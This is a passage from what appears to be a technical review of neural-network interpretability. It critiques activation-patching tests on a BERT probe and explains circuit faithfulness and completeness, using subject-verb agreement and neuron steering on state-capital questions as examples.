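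The study describes the signal as easy to inject and hard to erase, and takes this as evidence of redundancy. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but part of the difference arises because the two interventions differ in size. Half the texts were machine-written, so the overall mean lies midway between the two class means. Replacing a dimension with its mean therefore moves it, on average, only about half as far as patching in a value from the opposite class.

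More importantly, these interventions can't show what BERT uses, because none of BERT's layers ever processed the changed values. The probe is linear, so a patch changes its total by

Σⱼ wⱼ × (donor's value − original value)

summed over the patched dimensions. The search chose dimensions that help to distinguish the two classes, so patching them should change the verdict more often than patching random ones. The experiment confirms that the dense probe relies on the selected dimensions more than on random ones. To test BERT itself, one would have to insert the changed values in the middle of a run and measure something that BERT does, such as predicting a hidden word.

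### Small sets of neurons that control behaviour

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement by starting from the model's behaviour instead of a labelled property. They looked for a circuit, their term for the small set of neurons responsible for a behaviour. They used pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one ("are" over "is" after "The parents").

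They ranked neurons by estimated effect, which is the difference in a neuron's activation between the two openings multiplied by how sensitive the model's preference is to that neuron. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons on new sentences in two ways, using mean replacement. If m is the score difference between the verbs,

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m for the full model − m with nothing intact).

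Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's neurons and leaves the others intact. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose the score difference is 4 for the full model and 0 with every neuron replaced. A circuit that gives 3.8 by itself then has a faithfulness of 0.95. If replacing the circuit's neurons lowers the difference to 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

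The second measure, completeness, addresses the problem of the two pathways. In the network where Y = A or B, node A alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the network can still compute Y through B when A is removed. Only a set that contains both A and B does well on both measures.

About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. This figure includes the same neuron at different token positions, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. The sentences in each test followed a single template, and replacing a neuron's activation with its average preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The circuit therefore accounts for the choice between singular and plural verbs in these sentences, but not for everything the model needs to produce a verb.

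Arora and colleagues also studied the instruction-tuned version of the model on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the group associated with Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group associated with the idea of a state did not affect the top answer. They chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, which gave them some freedom to find one that worked.

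Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron more systematically. The neuron is in layer 23, and its automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour in a model of this size, so such neurons could exist for a sparse probe to find. But Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, while sparse probing selects them by how well they predict a label. To compare the two methods, one could train a sparse probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects on the same sentences, count how many of its neurons belong to the circuit, and measure the faithfulness and completeness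 of the probe's set.
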